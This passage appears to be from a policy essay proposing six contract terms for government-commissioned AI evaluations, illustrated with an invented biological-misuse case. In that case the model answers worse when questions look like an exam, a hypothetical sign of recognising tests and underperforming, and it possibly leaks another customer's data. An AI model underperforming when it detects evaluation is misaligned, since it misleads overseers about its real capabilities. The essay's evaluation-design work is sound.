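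Brundage runs an institute for AI verification and evaluation, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and SaferAI. According to the paper, not all of them endorse every claim in it. The research organisation GovAI has also published a white paper on embedded assessments, and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes earlier work on reviews of whether companies comply with safety rules. GovAI is a subcontractor on the AI Office's weapons contract, and its director of policy signed the Forum's letter and co-wrote the auditing paper. Stosz also co-wrote that paper. When these proposals agree, it may be partly because the same people worked on them.

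### The AI Office's workshops

The AI Office is working on some of the same problems. In July 2026 it presented a draft system for scoring external evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The experts were broadly positive but suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and management independence. In October the AI Office published the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under these requirements, evaluators should understand the risk they are assessing, know how to run evaluations, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office says its views may change.

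The requirements concern external evaluators who take part when developers assess their own models under the AI Act. Like the EU's rules on appointing experts, they cover independence from developers rather than from the Commission.

On 27 November, the AI Office invited proposals for an online workshop on embedded evaluations, to be held in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how the scope could expand during an evaluation and how to resolve "related disputes", without saying between whom. It also asks what evaluators should be allowed to publish, and on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report.

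The AI Office will select participants based on their written proposals, then circulate a document combining the submissions. The proposals give evaluators a good opportunity to suggest contract terms while the AI Office is still undecided. The office particularly welcomes submissions from people who have done embedded evaluations or plan to, so many of the proposals will probably suit evaluators.

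### Six terms for a commission on biological misuse

The rest of this section follows the biology case from the first draft of the contract to the final report. Suppose the government pays for 100 working days over 20 weeks, at €1,000 a day. The details are invented. Each of the six terms is partly borrowed from existing practice. "Untried" means that the public record of government AI evaluations contains no example.

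| Term | Precedent | Untried part |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the questions | Accountants and EFSA agree the task with whoever requests it | A record of the questions left out |
| Reserved share | US national laboratories, Rothschild's surcharge | A reserve in a short evaluation contract |
| Reporting serious findings | British skilled persons must report possible breaches | Covering dangers that break no rule |
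| Widening the scope | US special counsels must ask before taking on a new matter | A right to proceed if the commissioner doesn't answer |
| Scope statement | Accountants' reports, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI | Naming the questions a government refused |
| Publication after review | GAO's 30-day limit, Apollo's rules on redaction | Holding a government to a deadline |

### Negotiating the questions

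> Before signing, the commissioner tells the evaluator which decision the results will inform. Either side may propose changes to the questions. An annex lists up to five proposed questions that the contract leaves out, with the reasons.

In the first draft, the commissioner asks whether the model makes biological weapons easier to produce. The evaluator replies that it can't safely test this directly, and asks how the answer will be used. It learns that the developer wants to relax a safeguard and that the government must decide whether to object. The commissioner and evaluator agree to measure how many more volunteers without laboratory training complete harmless stand-in tasks with the model than with internet search alone.

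The evaluator also proposes checking whether the model gives worse answers when a question looks like part of a test. The commissioner leaves this out to save money, as noted in the annex.

A commissioner can still reject any question it would rather not have answered. The annex makes this riskier, because if a related problem emerges later, the record will show who rejected the question. Some officials may refuse to sign a contract with an annex for that reason. If leaving a question out would make the whole result misleading, the evaluator should turn down the job. Apollo Research already refuses work that would misrepresent its research, though a small evaluator with one client may not be able to afford that.

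Evaluators could also abuse the annex by proposing dozens of questions so that nobody can blame them for a gap. With a limit of five, they have to choose the questions they think matter.

### A reserved share

> The commissioner pays for 100 days of work on the set questions and 10 additional days. The evaluator chooses how to use the additional days within the field of AI safety, but must first write down the question and when it will stop. It may not use these days to finish the set work or develop a product. It reports every result, including when a search finds nothing.

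The earlier model of a 100-day evaluation gives a rough estimate of how much the extra days help. If there is a 5% probability that the decisive fact lies outside the set questions, the reserve raises the chance of finding it from 91.6% to 93.6%. Spending the same ten days on the set questions would raise it only to 92.6%. If the probability is 20%, the reserve raises the chance from 77.1% to 85.0%, compared with 78.0% for more work on the set questions.

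In week six, the evaluator notices the mismatch between exam answers and volunteers' conversations. It gives the model 60 harmless biology problems, each in both exam wording and a volunteer's wording. The model solves 24 in exam wording and 45 in the volunteer's wording. It solves 23 problems only in the volunteer's wording and two only in exam wording. If the wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 100,000 tries.

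This check affects how much anyone should trust the uplift figure, so the evaluator counts it against the 100 days. The evaluator then uses three days of the reserve to run the same comparison on ordinary programming problems and finds a similar gap.

One of the evaluator's researchers is writing a paper on how models recognise tests and would like to spend the other seven days on it. The written question and stopping point would make that visible but wouldn't prevent it, because the topic is clearly AI safety. Giving the commissioner a veto would prevent it, but would also let the commissioner block unwelcome questions. It seems better to accept the risk, since the evaluator can waste at most €10,000.

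### Serious findings that nobody asked about

> If the evaluator comes across evidence of serious danger or suspected lawbreaking, it reports this to the commissioner within two working days, whether or not a question covers it. The evaluator says how serious and how likely the problem seems. It has no duty to search for such evidence. No agreement with the developer may prevent the report. Within ten working days, the commissioner records what it will do.

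In week seven, a volunteer's screen briefly shows a few lines of a stranger's conversation about medical treatment. The model may be leaking other customers' data. A leak would be unrelated to biology, but it could harm people, and only the developer could fix it. The evaluator sends a short report the next day. In it, the evaluator describes the possible harm as serious but expresses only moderate confidence that the leak is real, having seen only one example.

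The commissioner might not want an unfavorable finding about a model its government has just bought for its hospitals. An official could acknowledge the report and do nothing. The contract should therefore name a second office, such as the government's auditors, to receive a copy. The developer should also learn of the finding quickly. The commissioner could pass on the details, or allow the evaluator to do so if the commissioner hasn't acted within a week.

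The developer may claim that the leaked lines are confidential customer data and that its agreement with the evaluator forbids any disclosure. The clause in the government contract can't override that agreement, since the developer never signed the contract. The commissioner should get the developer to accept the exception in writing before testing starts. If the developer refuses, the commissioner can decide whether it still wants to pay for an evaluation whose findings might not reach it.

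An evaluator might also exaggerate dangers to win follow-up work. Requiring it to estimate the likelihood and severity of each danger helps a little, because the commissioner can later check how often its warnings were justified.

### Widening the scope

> To add a question that needs more days or access, the evaluator sends the commissioner one page stating the question, the evidence for it, the decision the answer could affect, and the time and access required. Within five working days, the commissioner accepts, refuses with reasons, or gives the question to someone else. If the commissioner doesn't answer, the evaluator may do any part that fits within the reserve and needs no new access. Either side may ask an independent reviewer for an opinion within five more working days. The commissioner may order up to 20 extra days at the original price.

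Setting the price of the extra days in advance should make it easier to add a question without a new competition, much as the AI Office orders evaluations on demand. The reviewer can only recommend extra spending, because a government is unlikely to let an outsider commit its money.

In week eight, the evaluator asks for 15 days to investigate why the model gives worse answers when questions are worded like an exam, and whether it also does worse in hacking tests. The commissioner gives the hacking question to a cyber security team and approves 10 days on the biology question, including work on copies of the model from earlier in its training. This also handles the evaluator's conflict of interest fairly well, because the evaluator noticed the problem but doesn't automatically get all the work.

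The developer then refuses access to those copies, saying that they would reveal trade secrets and that its staff are too busy to supervise. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access that could make this dispute more specific:

- At the lowest, evaluators can question the model and read its outputs but get minimal information about it.
- The middle level adds limited access to the model's internal workings and substantial information.
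- The highest provides full access to its internals, including the ability to train it further.

They think the lowest level of access might suit a minor update, and the highest a model with a large jump in capabilities or one whose release depends on the results. These levels don't specifically cover the earlier copies, but the reviewer can use them as common terms for asking how much access the question needs.

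The same paper proposes safeguards from other industries to address some of the developer's practical objections, including reading rooms at the company, temporary accounts that expire automatically and one employee who coordinates the evaluation. Suppose the reviewer recommends three days of supervised access, but the developer offers only training records. In the EU, the Commission could compel access if the question served the objective in its original request. In a voluntary evaluation, the evaluator can only accept the records and report what it didn't get.

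A developer can also win a dispute by delaying. The contract should pause the time allowed for the disputed question while the evaluator waits for a decision, and let the evaluator continue with the other questions. Deadlines must fit the length of the work. Giving the commissioner five working days to reply takes up one-twentieth of this contract, but SecureBio's test of Astra would have ended before that deadline. For an evaluation that short, the parties would need to decide within a day.

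### The scope statement

> The report opens with a scope statement of no more than one page. It covers what the commissioner asked, what the evaluator tested and left out, which questions or access it requested but did not get, and what would make the results out of date. The evaluator decides the wording. The commissioner includes the statement whenever it shares the results.

By the end, 27 of the 60 volunteers with the model have completed the main task, compared with 15 of the 60 with only internet search. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 37 points. The scope statement reads:

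> The commissioner asked how much the model helps people without laboratory training. The evaluator tested one version, without safeguards, on 120 volunteers and harmless stand-in tasks. It did not test trained biologists or the model's safeguards. The model gave worse answers when questions were worded like an exam, so the uplift figure may be too low. The evaluator could not establish the cause because the developer refused access to earlier copies of the model. Before the work began, the commissioner declined to include a question about this behaviour. The results no longer apply if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools.

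ISED thinks evaluators should disclose enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. The last sentence adapts a proposal by Brundage and colleagues that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold.

The commissioner will probably object to the sentence about its own refusal. It could correctly argue that it had good reasons at the time, and the evaluator should add them if asked. But the commissioner should not be able to delete the sentence, because readers would then blame the gap entirely on the developer. The developer may want the statement to say that it offered training records instead, which is also fair. Since the evaluator has a reason to shift blame to the other two, both should see a draft and be able to correct the facts.

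### Publication after review

> The evaluator removes dangerous details from the draft report and sends it to the commissioner and the developer before publication. Within 30 days, either may ask the evaluator to redact specific passages to protect security, trade secrets, personal data or a legal investigation, but not because a finding is unfavourable. The reviewer settles disagreements within ten more working days. The evaluator may then publish, marking redactions and explaining how they affect the conclusions. If the law prevents publication, the commissioner announces within the same period that the evaluation took place, unless the law forbids that too.

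The Forum's letter likewise allows developers to redact only for a limited time and on a short list of grounds. The developer would have to agree to these terms before the evaluation starts. In the biology case, the developer reasonably asks the evaluator to remove a description of its training method, but it also asks the evaluator to remove the gap between 24 and 45 correct answers, which isn't reasonable. The commissioner already has the full results, so it can decide about the safeguard without waiting for publication.

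A commissioner that dislikes the uplift figure might call it a security matter, so whoever reviews that claim needs a security clearance and should work outside the office that ordered the evaluation. A government can still classify the whole report, and no contract can override that. Signing the publication terms early still helps, because to hide an embarrassing result the commissioner would then have to break a promise.

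The evaluator may also want to publish too much, since an alarming result would bring it attention. The reviewer can stop the evaluator from revealing dangerous details but not from writing an exaggerated summary, so the commissioner should be able to publish a short reply alongside the report.

The commissioner can also follow all six terms and then hire someone else the next time. Bak-Coleman's point about future access applies equally to future contracts, and no clause in the current contract can guarantee the next one. A government could reduce the pressure this puts on evaluators by letting a different office choose them, or by assigning them at random from a list of qualified organisations, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors. The AI Office's scores might eventually provide such a list, but random assignment will work only in fields with enough evaluators.
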